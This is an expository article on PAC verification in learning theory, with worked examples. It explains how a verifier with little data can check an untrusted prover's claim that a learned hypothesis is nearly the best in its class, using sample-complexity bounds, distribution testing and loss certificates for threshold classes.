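# PAC verification: checking a learned hypothesis with less data than learning it takes

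## Why can a test set not show that a model is nearly the best available?

PAC verification is a kind of interactive proof for machine learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea. An untrusted prover, who has plenty of data, proposes a rule that predicts labels. The prover claims that this rule does nearly as well as the best rule in a class that the prover and verifier both know in advance. The verifier, who has much less data, questions the prover and then accepts or rejects the rule. The subject belongs to learning theory, and its main question is how many examples the verifier must collect compared with someone who learns the rule from scratch.

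Shafer's lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026) present the problem as a buyer deciding whether to pay a million dollars for a model that scores 80% on a validation set. Suppose a buyer tests a classifier on a small amount of fresh data and finds that it mislabels 15% of the examples. That may be an excellent result on a hard problem or a poor one on an easy problem, and the error rate alone doesn't show which.

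### What the buyer can measure

An example is a pair (x, y): an input x, say a medical scan, and its label y, which is 0 or 1. Examples come independently from a distribution D that nobody knows. A hypothesis h is a function from inputs to labels, and its loss L(h) is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from D. The hypothesis class H is a fixed, known set of such functions, for instance everything that a neural network of one particular architecture can compute. Write L(H) for the lowest loss in the class. A hypothesis is ε-good if

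L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

If ε is 5 percentage points, a classifier with 15% loss is ε-good when the best member of the class has 12% loss, but not when the best member has 3% loss.

The buyer can estimate L(h) with little data by running the classifier on m fresh examples and taking the fraction it gets wrong. The chance that her estimate is off by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2mt²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its mean. Setting this bound equal to δ gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). At 95% confidence, she needs 738 examples for an estimate within 5 percentage points and about 18,400 for one within a single point. The number of examples doesn't depend on the size of the model or the richness of the class.

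The test works only if the seller fixed the model before the buyer drew her sample, since otherwise he could have tuned the model to it. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* and find that the seller's help mostly can't shrink the sample. When the true error rate is not close to 0 or 1 and the buyer cannot choose which examples she gets, she needs order 1/t² fresh examples whatever the seller does. His help reduces only the number of those examples on which she must evaluate the model herself, to order 1/t.

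### What learning costs

An algorithm agnostically PAC learns the class H if, for every distribution D and every ε and δ above zero, it outputs an ε-good hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ given enough examples. "Agnostic" means that the labels can relate to the class in any way. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that suffices.

That number depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, meaning that its hypotheses can produce every possible labelling of those points. For example, in the class of intervals on a line, each hypothesis labels points inside its interval 1 and points outside it 0. This class shatters any two points, because some interval covers both, some interval covers neither, and for each point some interval covers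 it alone. It can't shatter three points, because an interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one, which rules out the labels 1, 0, 1. Intervals therefore have d = 2. By the same reasoning about alternating labels, unions of k intervals have d = 2k.

On a shattered set, knowing the right labels at d − 1 of the points gives no hint about the last one. The learner has to settle each point separately. If the label at each point leans only slightly, by about ε, towards 0 or towards 1, it takes about 1/ε² examples at that point to see which way, and there are d points. Hence a cost of order d/ε². The exact statement, which Goldwasser and colleagues quote from the classical literature, is that agnostic PAC learning takes

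Θ((d + log(1/δ))/ε²)

examples, where Θ means that this many suffice and are necessary, up to constant factors. They suffice because of uniform convergence: with a sample of that size, the observed error rates of all the hypotheses in the class lie within ε of their true losses simultaneously, and the learner can take the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives the same order, d/ε², for estimating every loss in the class at once.

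The buyer's test set needs on the order of 1/ε² examples, while learning needs on the order of d/ε². For d = 1,000 and ε = 5%, ignoring constants, that is 400 examples against 400,000. If a test set were enough to verify a hypothesis, verification would need fewer examples than learning by a factor of d.

### When the class contains a perfect hypothesis

A test set is enough in the realizable case, where we assume that at least one hypothesis in the class has zero loss. Then L(H) = 0, so a hypothesis is ε-good exactly when its own loss is at most ε.

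In the test Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the verifier draws on the order of 1/ε² examples, enough to estimate the proposed hypothesis's loss to within ε/10 with probability 9/10. It accepts if the hypothesis mislabels at most a fraction 0.9ε of the examples. The verifier accepts a hypothesis with loss at most 0.8ε, and rejects one with loss above ε, with probability at least 9/10 in each case. If the prover can supply a hypothesis with no errors, the verifier can instead reject at the first mistake. A hypothesis with loss above ε then passes on all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm), so ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep this probability below δ. For ε = δ = 5%, that is 60 examples.

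Learning in the realizable case takes fewer examples than agnostic learning, but the number still grows with d. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves this using a distribution over d + 1 inputs that the class shatters, with probability 1 − 4ε on one input and the remaining 4ε spread evenly over the other d. A rough count explains the dependence on d. The learner can only guess the labels of rare inputs it has not seen, and it gets about half of those guesses wrong. To bring its loss down to ε, it must have seen about half of the d rare inputs. Only a fraction 4ε of the examples are rare inputs, so it needs at least about d/(8ε) examples. Hanneke proved the matching upper bound in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), which settled a long-standing question.

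The amount of data needed to learn grows without limit as d increases, while the verifier's test set stays the same size.

Such gaps come from strong assumptions, in classification and elsewhere. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) gives an example with graphs. The unknown object is a perfect matching, a set of edges that pairs off all n vertices, and each data point is a random edge from it. Finding the matching takes order n edges, because the learner has to see nearly all of them. To verify a proposed list, the verifier first checks that the list is a perfect matching, then draws about log(1/δ)/ε edges and rejects if any of them is missing from the list. This works because any two perfect matchings on the same vertices have equally many edges, so a prover who lists a false edge has to leave out a true one, which the verifier's sample can include. If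 the graph is only assumed to have a bounded number of edges at each vertex, a prover can add false edges that no sample will contradict, and the gap shrinks to order n edges for learning against order √n for verification.

How quickly does the price of learning rise when the promise fails by a little? Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled this up to constants for every value of the lowest loss L*. Solving their bound for the number of examples gives roughly

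(d + log(1/δ)) · (L*/ε² + 1/ε).

At L* = 0 only the 1/ε term remains, which is the realizable rate. At L* = 15% and ε = 5% the bracket is four times as large as in the realizable case, and at ε = 1% sixteen times. (These are growth rates only: the constant in their proof runs to hundreds of millions.)

The buyer can face the same problem even when every input has one definite correct label. The setting can still be agnostic, because the true labelling rule may lie outside the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier result that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d takes order d/ε² examples to learn under these conditions.

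### When nobody knows the lowest loss

The test above can be adapted to any known value of L(H). If a source the buyer trusted told her that L(H) was 12%, she would raise her threshold by 12 points and proceed as before. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that the test works unchanged if L(H) is known only to be at most ε/2, because an honest prover can still get below 0.8ε and any hypothesis with loss at most ε is ε-good. In the agnostic case, the buyer does not know L(H), which depends on every hypothesis in the class, including those nobody has shown her.

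In a constructed example, a million inputs are equally likely, and the hypothesis class contains every possible labeling of them. The seller offers the hypothesis that labels every input 0. There are two possible worlds to compare.

- The labels are pure noise. Each time an input turns up, its label is 1 with probability 15%, regardless of what it was before. No hypothesis has a loss below 15%, so the seller's offer is the best in the class.
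- Each input has a permanent label, and a random 15% or so of the inputs have the label 1. The seller's hypothesis again errs about 15% of the time, but some member of the class makes no errors at all.

The buyer draws 100 examples. The chance that any input appears twice is about half a percent. If none does, her sample has the same distribution in both worlds. It consists of 100 different inputs, each with a 15% chance of the label 1. No analysis of such a sample can show whether her hypothesis is the best in the class or 15 points worse than the best.

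With several thousand examples she would see repeated inputs, and could check whether their labels ever changed. Mutreja and Shafer compare two worlds that are harder to tell apart. In one, the labels on a shattered set are completely random, and the lowest loss is 1/2. In the other, the labels are biased by ε towards one unknown hypothesis, and the lowest loss is 1/2 − ε. She cannot distinguish these worlds by checking whether a repeated input's label changes, because it can change in both.

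The buyer could try to estimate L(H) without finding the hypothesis that attains it. Uniform convergence would give her that estimate, but it takes order d/ε² examples, enough for her to learn a hypothesis herself. For some classes, no method does much better. Goldwasser and colleagues study a class of VC dimension d in which each function is made up of d simple thresholds. They prove that deciding whether the lowest loss is below α or above β, for any fixed α < β < 1/2, takes order d examples up to logarithmic factors. Their proof shows that a method using fewer examples could also estimate how many different outcomes a distribution has from fewer samples than a known lower bound allows.

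The result does not carry over to every class. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong, 2018) shows that about √d examples are enough to estimate how well the best linear model in d features would fit, although finding that model takes about d. The √d figure is for isotropic data, in which the features are uncorrelated and vary equally. When the correlations between features are unknown, Kong assumes that the label is a linear function of the features plus independent noise. The number of examples needed then still grows more slowly than d, but comes closer to d as the buyer asks for more precision. Kong obtains similar figures for linear classifiers in a particular model of binary labels. These results don't help a buyer who can't vouch for such assumptions. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022), from related research on learners that rely on assumptions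 about their inputs, calls the difficulty of confirming that an agnostic learner has succeeded a major and often overlooked issue.

### Checking a description of a distribution

The buyer can also get help from the seller, who has far more data and wants her to accept the model. He can send her claims about the distribution D itself. She shouldn't take them on trust, but checking such a claim can take far fewer samples than arriving at it.

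Total variation distance, the standard measure of how far apart two distributions P and Q are, is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. For a finite set of outcomes, it equals half the sum of |P(i) − Q(i)| over all outcomes i. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. The loss of a hypothesis h is the probability of the event that h(x) differs from y, so if two distributions are within ε of each other, the losses of any hypothesis under them differ by at most ε.

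Learning an unknown distribution over n outcomes to within distance ε takes on the order of n/ε² samples, roughly because there are n separate probabilities to estimate. On the order of √n/ε² samples are enough for an identity tester, which is given a complete description of a distribution and only has to decide whether the unknown one matches it.

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday already exceeds one half, even though the year has 365 days, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, m samples form about m²/2 pairs, and if all n outcomes are equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/n, so matches start to appear once m is around √n. Suppose the seller claims that a million outcomes are equally likely, but half of them never occur. In 5,000 samples the buyer should see about 12 or 13 matching pairs if the claim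 is true, and about 25 if it is false. She can tell from this difference that the claim is wrong, even though she has far too few samples to list the missing outcomes. With far fewer than √n samples, she would see no matches in either case and could not tell whether the claim was true.

Smaller deviations take more samples to detect. If the true distribution lies at distance ε from uniform, the expected number of coincidences rises by a factor of at least 1 + 4ε². The count is about m²/(2n), and it fluctuates by about its square root, m/√(2n). The excess of 2ε²m²/n exceeds that fluctuation once m reaches the order of √n/ε². To test a description other than the uniform distribution, the tester can compare the number of times each outcome occurs with the number the description predicts, square the differences, subtract what chance alone would contribute, and add up the results.

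A tester that accepted only perfect descriptions would be useless in practice, because an honest prover has learned D from finite data and his description is slightly off. The protocols for PAC verification therefore use a tolerant version, which Mutreja and Shafer state as follows. Given a description of P̃ and order √n·log(1/δ)/ε² samples from P, the tester

- accepts with probability at least 1 − δ if the distance between P and P̃ is at most ε/√n;
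- rejects with probability at least 1 − δ if the distance is more than ε.

In between it may do either.

The tolerance is so narrow that an honest prover needs order n²/ε² samples to get within ε/√n, by the learning rate above. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, the verifier draws 10,000 samples and the prover draws ten billion, though a million would be enough to learn the distribution to within ε. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) shows how far the tolerance can be relaxed. With the same order of √n/ε² samples, a tester can tolerate errors up to the smaller of 1/√n and ε/n^(1/4), which in the example is ten times looser and means the prover needs a hundred times fewer samples. Beyond that point the verifier needs more samples. To accept every description within ε/2 and reject those beyond ε, she needs order n/log n for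 a fixed ε, barely fewer than she would need to learn the distribution.

When there are few possible inputs, the buyer can use the tester directly. With k inputs and two labels, there are n = 2k outcomes. The seller sends a table of their probabilities, and the buyer tests it with order √k/ε² samples. If it passes, she uses the table to find the hypothesis with the lowest loss, without further data. That hypothesis is ε-good if the table is within ε/2 of the true distribution. For a class that shatters all k inputs, d equals k, so the number of samples she needs grows with √d rather than d.

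For inputs such as images, the number of outcomes is far larger than d, and testing a complete table would take the verifier far more data than learning. The seller then needs a much shorter message that still determines L(H). One example is a certificate of loss, which lets the verifier check that every hypothesis in the class has at least a stated loss.

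## What must a proof about a learned hypothesis guarantee?

A message about the distribution D helps the buyer only if an honest seller can use it to get a good model accepted and no seller can use it to get a bad one accepted. Goldwasser and colleagues defined PAC verification by these two requirements.

### The definition

The verifier V and the prover P are algorithms. Both are given the class H, the accuracy ε and the permitted failure probability δ, but not D. Each has an oracle, which returns one data item per request. In the simplest case, both oracles return independent examples from D. Each algorithm also has private random bits.

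The two take turns sending messages, which can be any strings of bits. Typically the prover first sends a hypothesis, and the rest of the exchange concerns whether that hypothesis is nearly the best in the class. At some point the verifier stops and outputs either a hypothesis h or the word "reject". The pair (V, P) PAC verifies H if two conditions hold for all ε and δ above zero and every distribution D:

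- Completeness: when V interacts with the honest prover P, it outputs a hypothesis h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: when V interacts with any prover P′ whatsoever, it outputs a hypothesis h with L(h) > L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

A verifier that always rejects is sound but not complete. A verifier that ignores the prover and learns the class from order d/ε² examples is both sound and complete, so the definition doesn't require the verifier to use less data than learning takes. The research question is how many fewer examples a verifier can use.

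Soundness must hold for every distribution D and every prover, including one designed for D. A cheating prover may therefore know D exactly, and it may also have unlimited computing power. The buyer's protection depends entirely on the verifier's samples and random bits, which the prover can't see unless the verifier reveals them. Cryptographers often accept a weaker guarantee, soundness only against cheaters with limited computing power. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) calls protocols with this weaker guarantee "arguments" and reserves the word "proof" for those with unconditional soundness. Its own protocols are arguments, and they rely on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. PAC verification, as Goldwasser and colleagues define it, requires a proof in this sense, with soundness that doesn't depend on limiting the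 prover's computing power.

Soundness limits the probability that the buyer accepts any given bad model to at most δ. A hostile prover can still leave her without a model by sending nonsense that she rejects. The share of bad models among those she accepts can also exceed δ. If δ is 5% and she receives 1,000 bad offers and 50 good ones, she may accept up to about 50 bad models, so roughly half of the models she accepts may be bad.

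Completeness is guaranteed only when the prover's oracle samples from the same D as the verifier's, so a well-meaning seller whose data comes from a slightly different population has no assurance that the buyer will accept his model. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the case where the two data sources differ, for instance because the prover's labels are less noisy.

### Variants of the definition

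Several choices in the definition affect how many examples a verifier needs, and results for one variant often don't carry over to another.

Factor-α verification loosens the benchmark by allowing the accepted loss to reach α·L(H) + ε, for some α of at least 1. If L(H), the best loss in the class, is 12% and ε is 5 percentage points, α = 1 allows a loss of 17% and α = 2 allows 29%. The extra slack disappears when L(H) is zero, but it makes the guarantee nearly useless when L(H) is large. Once L(H) reaches 25%, α = 2 allows a hypothesis that does no better than a coin toss. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol for a class built from thresholds has α = 2, and they ask whether there is a simple way to reduce it to 1. Mutreja and Shafer later changed the benchmark from the best hypothesis in a class to the output of a particular algorithm.

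A proper verifier outputs only hypotheses from H, whatever the prover does, while an improper verifier may output any function with a low enough loss. The distinction matters most for impossibility results. Goldwasser and colleagues construct classes for which a verifier needs about as many examples as a learner, but their proof covers only proper verifiers with α = 1. It doesn't rule out an improper verifier that needs fewer examples for these classes.

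The definition can also cover a restricted family of distributions instead of all of them, such as those in which every n-bit input is equally likely and a fixed function determines the labels. This is still an agnostic setting, because the function need not belong to H. Restricting the family makes protocols easier to design, but soundness then holds only inside it, and the buyer needs some other reason to believe her data belong there. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) allows one family for completeness and another for soundness. It builds on testable learning, where an algorithm may refuse to answer if its inputs don't follow an assumed distribution, such as a Gaussian, but any hypothesis it does output must be good under every distribution. If a verification protocol likewise assumes a restricted family for completeness but requires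 soundness under every distribution, a false assumption can lead the buyer to reject a model but can't make her accept a bad one.

The two parties may have different kinds of data. A company that can run experiments may be able to make membership queries, which ask for the label of any input it chooses, while its customer sees only random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for this setting, for a class that researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm can learn from random examples alone. The protocol therefore helps the customer even if it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed.

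Protocols also differ in how many messages the prover and verifier exchange. In the simplest ones, the prover sends a single message and the verifier checks it. With more rounds, the verifier can ask questions and hide among them some whose answers it already knows, so it will probably catch a prover who lies often.

Finally, Goldwasser and colleagues require double efficiency: the verifier and the honest prover must both run in time, and use a number of samples, polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and parameters of the class such as its VC dimension. Cheating provers face no such limit. This requirement excludes protocols whose honest prover would be impractical to run. For example, 30 yes-or-no features give about a billion possible inputs, so a prover that had to send an accurate table of their probabilities would need billions of examples, even if the class were simple.

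### An honest seller and a seller with skewed data

In an invented example, a hospital wants to buy a rule that flags patients as ill using a blood marker that the laboratory reports as low, medium or high. The class contains four rules: flag everyone, flag medium and high, flag only high, and flag nobody. The hospital sets ε to 5 percentage points. The table shows how patients divide at the hospital and in a second set of records from elsewhere.

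| Marker | Hospital, ill | Hospital, well | Other records, ill | Other records, well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 47% | 8% | 42% |
| Medium | 14% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| High | 29% | 3% | 26% | 6% |

At the hospital, the rule "flag medium and high" is wrong for 3 + 4 + 3 = 10% of patients, and "flag only high" is wrong for 3 + 14 + 3 = 20%. The other two rules do much worse.

The first seller has trained on a large sample of patients from the hospital's own population. He sends the rule "flag medium and high" and a table of the six shares, which matches the hospital's columns apart from small errors. The buyer draws fresh examples and runs an identity tester, set to reject any table more than 2.5 percentage points from the truth in total variation distance. The table passes, so she uses it to compute the loss of all four rules. None has a lower loss than the seller's rule, so she accepts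 his rule.

The second seller has trained on the other records. In those records, "flag only high" is wrong for 20% of patients and "flag medium and high" for 26%, so he offers "flag only high" and states a loss of 20%. For the buyer's patients, this rule is 10 percentage points worse than the best one. She would miss this if she only ran a test set, because she would measure a loss of about 20%, as he stated. She catches him because he also has to send his table, which lists 6% of patients as ill with a medium marker. In 10,000 fresh examples she should see about 600 such patients, give or take a few dozen, but she sees about 1,400 and rejects his rule.

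A more cunning seller might invent a table to support the bad rule. On that table, "flag only high" must do at least as well as "flag medium and high", though it is really 10 points worse. If a table is at distance t from the truth, each loss computed from it is off by at most t, so the difference between two losses is off by at most 2t. The invented table must therefore be at least 5 points from the truth, which is twice the distance at which the tester is set to reject. The seller gains nothing from perfect knowledge of the hospital's patients or unlimited computing time, because every table that supports his rule is too far from the truth.

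With only six outcomes, the buyer could easily have found the best rule herself. The protocol saves data when there are many possible inputs and the class shatters them all.

### Why a proof of correct training is not enough

Cryptography already offers protocols for delegating computation. A client gives a program and an input to a powerful server, which returns the output with a proof that the client can check much faster than she could run the program. The proof establishes that the program produces that output on that input.

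Suppose the second seller supplies such a proof. The input is his set of records, the program picks the rule with the fewest errors on them, and the output is "flag only high". Each part of the claim is true, so the buyer's check succeeds and she accepts a rule that is 10 points worse than the best. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a general-purpose delegation protocol can't detect skewed or low-quality training data, whether the seller used it deliberately or by accident. Even with good data and correct execution, training a neural network can end in a local minimum, a poor solution that no small adjustment improves. In either case, a PAC verifier has to reject the resulting model if it is not ε-good. How the prover found a good hypothesis doesn't matter, so the seller need not follow any agreed training procedure.

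*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies the same reasoning to estimating how much individual training examples contribute to a model's behaviour. It rejects cryptographic delegation partly because computing the estimates already pushes the prover to the limit of what is feasible, and the cryptography would add a massive overhead. It also argues that standard cryptographic checks would not show whether the estimates were close to the best possible ones, even if the prover had computed them exactly as promised.

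The buyer can avoid skewed data by supplying the data herself. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) describes a general protocol in which the verifier and prover first agree on a random sample whose size grows in proportion to d. The prover returns a hypothesis that makes nearly the fewest errors on this sample, then uses an interactive proof for computations to show that no hypothesis in the class does much better on it. Because the sample is large enough for uniform convergence, the hypothesis is also nearly the best under D. The verifier avoids the search for that hypothesis, which can be very hard computationally, but still has to collect about as many examples as a learner would.

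### Property testing and proofs about distributions

In property testing, an algorithm with no prover examines a small part of an unknown object and decides whether the object has some property. In 1998, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron began to study a version that accompanies learning, in which the tester receives examples from D and decides whether L(H) is zero or at least ε. The tester doesn't have to produce a hypothesis, but it doesn't receive one either, which can make its task much harder than the verifier's. In the realizable case, the verifier only needs a test set, while the tester has to find out whether any hypothesis in the class fits the data. When L(H) may be above zero, the corresponding task is to estimate L(H) to within a small error. An algorithm that can do this can also check a proposed hypothesis, so verification is essentially no harder. For one class, Goldwasser and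 colleagues show that the prover's help reduces the number of examples needed to roughly its square root.

Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, added a prover to the testing of distributions. Their verifier must accept if D has a stated property, and reject if D is more than ε in total variation distance from every distribution that has it. "Every hypothesis in H has a loss of at least 15%" is such a property, so their model includes the difficult part of PAC verification. The main difference is that their honest prover knows D completely. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that knowing D to within order ε would suffice. But learning D even that closely would take the prover too many samples for double efficiency, because the number of possible outcomes is typically exponential in the input length.

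Chiesa and Gur's results also show that the number of samples a verifier needs can depend heavily on how it communicates with the prover. For a fixed ε, a single message of order n·log n bits lets a verifier check any property of a distribution over n outcomes with order √n samples. For some properties, such as being uniform, no single message of any length reduces the number of samples below that order. Chiesa and Gur also give a property that takes about √n samples to test without a prover, but only a constant number of samples and about log n bits of communication with an interactive prover. This requires the verifier to keep its random choices secret. If it reveals them as it makes them, the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least of the order of the number of samples needed without a prover.

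Later work on distributions has also considered more realistic provers. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* studies what an honest prover can prove in polynomial time. But *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) still uses the older assumption of an all-powerful prover, which has plenty of data while the verifier has little.

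### Proposed uses

Goldwasser and colleagues propose two uses. In the first, a client pays a company for a model, and the company supplies a proof that the model is ε-good. Outsourcing makes economic sense for the client only where verification is much cheaper than learning. They leave practical protocols for commonly used machine learning problems to future work. The guarantee also depends on the choice of H. In the hospital example, the proof shows that no other rule based on the three marker levels is much better, but a rule that also used the patient's age might be.

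The second use is to check scientific studies with less new data than a full replication would take. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a study typically claims that one particular hypothesis has a certain accuracy, which an ordinary test set can check. But they point out that some studies also make a claim about alternatives. For example, a study might report that people who play the accordion get a certain cancer more often. Accordion players may just be older, so the researchers have to show that no explanation based on age and other background variables predicts the disease better. The same applies to a regression study that claims to have found the best formula of a given type.

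Their other two examples come from studies that search the genome for variants associated with a disease. The first is a list of the 100 variants with the strongest association. Goldwasser and colleagues measure the list's quality by summing squared errors over all variants, and acknowledge that checking it is similar to PAC verification but technically not an instance of it. The second is a negative result, such as the claim that no variant on a certain chromosome is associated with the disease. Here the class contains one hypothesis per variant, which predicts the disease in everyone who carries that variant, plus two constant hypotheses, "everyone has it" and "nobody has it". Verifying the claim means verifying that one of the constants is ε-good.

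This last example fits the definition less well than it seems to. Suppose 1% of people have the disease, and a variant raises a carrier's risk to 10%. Most carriers are still healthy, so "nobody has it" remains a better prediction than "carriers have it". A verifier would correctly accept that constant hypothesis, even though the variant is strongly associated with the disease. Verification also can't save much data here. A class of a million variants has a VC dimension of at most 19, because shattering 20 points takes more than a million hypotheses. Ignoring constants, learning such a class therefore takes at most about 20 times as much data as a test set.

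Goldwasser and colleagues write that their work doesn't address most causes of the replication crisis, including the incentives that researchers and journals face, weak statistical training, and incomplete publication of data and procedures. They expect verification to help most where researchers accept some errors and try to balance false positives against false negatives. Verification saves resources compared with replication only when it takes fewer samples than the original study used. They add that it might sometimes give stronger evidence than repeating the study, because it reaches the result in a different way.

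## How can a prover show that every hypothesis in a class does badly?

To show that a hypothesis with 20% loss is nearly the best in its class, a prover has to convince the verifier that no other member of the class does much better. The class may be infinite, so the prover can't check every member. For some classes, Goldwasser and colleagues use a certificate of loss instead. The certificate describes mistakes that no hypothesis in the class can avoid, and the verifier measures how common those mistakes are.

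### One message from the prover

The prover sends a single message containing a hypothesis h, a number ℓ, and a certificate that every hypothesis in the class has a loss of at least ℓ. The verifier then draws fresh examples. It runs h on a test set to check whether its loss is at most about ℓ, and it uses the certificate to check whether L(H), the lowest loss in the class, is at least about ℓ. If both are true, h is nearly the best in the class.

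The prover writes its message without seeing the verifier's examples, so we can analyse each possible message separately. If no fixed message leads the verifier to accept a bad hypothesis with probability above δ, then a prover that chooses its message at random can't do so either.

The same scheme works for any class if someone can find certificates for it that an honest prover can produce from data and a verifier can check with few samples.

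### A single threshold

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with threshold functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The function with threshold t labels an input x as 1 if x ≥ t and as 0 otherwise. For example, a clinic might use such a function to flag every patient whose test result reaches a cut-off.

As x increases, a threshold function switches from 0 to 1 and never switches back. So if an example with label 1 lies to the left of an example with label 0, no threshold function can get both right.

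A certificate uses this fact on a larger scale. It consists of two cut points, a and b, with a ≤ b. Let A be the event that an example has x < a and label 1, and let B be the event that it has x ≥ b and label 0. The prover claims that A and B each have probability ℓ. For any threshold t, there are two possibilities:

- If t < a, the function labels every input from b upwards as 1, so it is wrong on all of B.
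- If t ≥ a, the function labels every input below a as 0, so it is wrong on all of A.

In both cases the loss is at least the smaller of the two probabilities, so the verifier can bound the loss of infinitely many hypotheses by measuring the probabilities of two events.

The prover's figures come from data and will be slightly off. Goldwasser and colleagues call a certificate η-valid if

|P(A) − ℓ| + |P(B) − ℓ| ≤ η.

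Every threshold then has a loss of at least ℓ − η. To check a certificate, the verifier draws on the order of log(1/δ)/η² examples, computes the fractions that fall in A and in B, and accepts if the two fractions' deviations from ℓ add up to less than 1.5η. With probability at least 1 − δ, this test accepts a certificate that is η-valid and rejects one that is not 2η-valid.

### Why a certificate may show only half of the loss

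Suppose the best threshold t has a loss of 20%, made up of the 12% of examples that have label 1 and lie to its left and the 8% that have label 0 and lie to its right. If the prover sets both cut points at t, then A has probability 12% but B has only 8%, so the certificate shows a loss of only 8%.

The prover can do better by moving the cut points. It moves a to the left of t until A has probability 10%. The stretch between a and t now contains the remaining 2% of examples with label 1. It must also contain at least 2% with label 0, since otherwise a threshold at a would have a lower loss than the one at t. The prover can therefore move b left too, without passing a, until B gains 2 percentage points and also reaches 10%. The certificate now shows that every threshold has a loss of at least 10%. An honest prover that knows the distribution can always certify half of the true loss by the same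 steps.

Sometimes no certificate of this kind can show more. Suppose exactly 2% of examples with label 0 lie between a and t. Then exactly 10% of all examples have label 1 and lie to the left of a, and exactly 10% have label 0 and lie to its right. Moving the first cut point left makes A smaller, and moving it right makes B smaller because the second cut point must stay at or beyond the first. The certificate can therefore prove a loss of at most 10%, though the true loss is 20%, because the best threshold makes mistakes on both sides and the argument includes only those on one side.

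If the verifier required the loss of h to be close to the certified 10%, it would reject the best threshold in this example. It therefore has to accept losses up to twice the certified value, which a cheating prover can exploit. The table shows two constructed populations, with the examples in each row spread evenly over the range of inputs.

| Input x | Population 1, label 0 | Population 1, label 1 | Population 2, label 0 | Population 2, label 1 |
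|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 20% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 20% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 5% | 20% | 0% | 40% |

In both populations, the prover proposes a threshold at 0.5, sets both cut points there, and claims ℓ = 10%. The verifier accepts both times because the proposed threshold has a loss of 20% and A and B each have probability 10%. The proposed threshold is the best one in population 1, but in population 2 a threshold at 0.25 has a loss of only 10%, so the verifier has accepted a hypothesis with twice the lowest loss.

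The protocol therefore gives factor-2 verification, meaning that an accepted hypothesis has a loss of at most 2·L(H) + ε. Mutreja and Shafer later removed the factor 2 by having the prover send a different kind of message.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume here that no single input has positive probability, so the prover can always place a cut point with exactly the right weight to its left. For a finite set of inputs, they let the certificate include only a stated fraction of the weight at the cut point. This fraction is a multiple of 1/N for some whole number N, which is precise enough if N is at least 1/η.

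For a single threshold, the protocol doesn't reduce the amount of data the verifier needs. The class has VC dimension 1, because a threshold function can give one point either label but can't label two points 1 and then 0. For a fixed δ, learning the best threshold takes order 1/ε² examples. The verifier's checks need the same order of examples, so it might as well learn the threshold itself and avoid the factor 2.

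### Many thresholds side by side

To make verification need less data than learning, Goldwasser and colleagues divide the line from 0 to d into d intervals of length 1 and give each hypothesis a separate threshold in each interval. The clinic, for example, might use a different cut-off for each of d age groups. They chose this class because it has simple certificates.

The VC dimension of the class is d. The class shatters a set with one point in each interval. Any d + 1 points include two in the same interval, and no hypothesis can label those two 1 and then 0. Agnostic learning therefore takes order d/ε² examples.

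A certificate for this class is a list of d certificates, one per interval. The certificate for interval i consists of cut points aᵢ and bᵢ and a claimed probability ℓᵢ for each of the events Aᵢ and Bᵢ, which are defined as before but within the interval. In each interval, every hypothesis in the class is wrong on all of Aᵢ or all of Bᵢ. The intervals don't overlap, so the losses add up to at least ℓ = ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_d, less any error in the claimed probabilities. As with one threshold, an honest prover can certify half of the true loss.

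The verifier would need too many examples to measure each event separately. If d is 10,000 and ℓ is 10%, an average Aᵢ has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the verifier would need about 100,000 examples to see it even once.

The verifier could use a few examples to estimate the total probability of all the Aᵢ and of all the Bᵢ, but a prover could easily defeat that check. Suppose every example in an odd-numbered interval has label 1, every example in an even-numbered interval has label 0, and all intervals are equally likely. The prover chooses cut points so that Aᵢ covers all of each odd interval and Bᵢ covers all of each even one. It claims that every Aᵢ and every Bᵢ has probability 1/(2d), which would mean that no hypothesis has a loss below 50%. Both totals are 50%, as claimed, but the hypothesis that labels the odd intervals 1 and the even intervals 0 is in the class and makes no errors.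 The certificate shows that every hypothesis makes errors only if Aᵢ and Bᵢ both have weight in the same interval.

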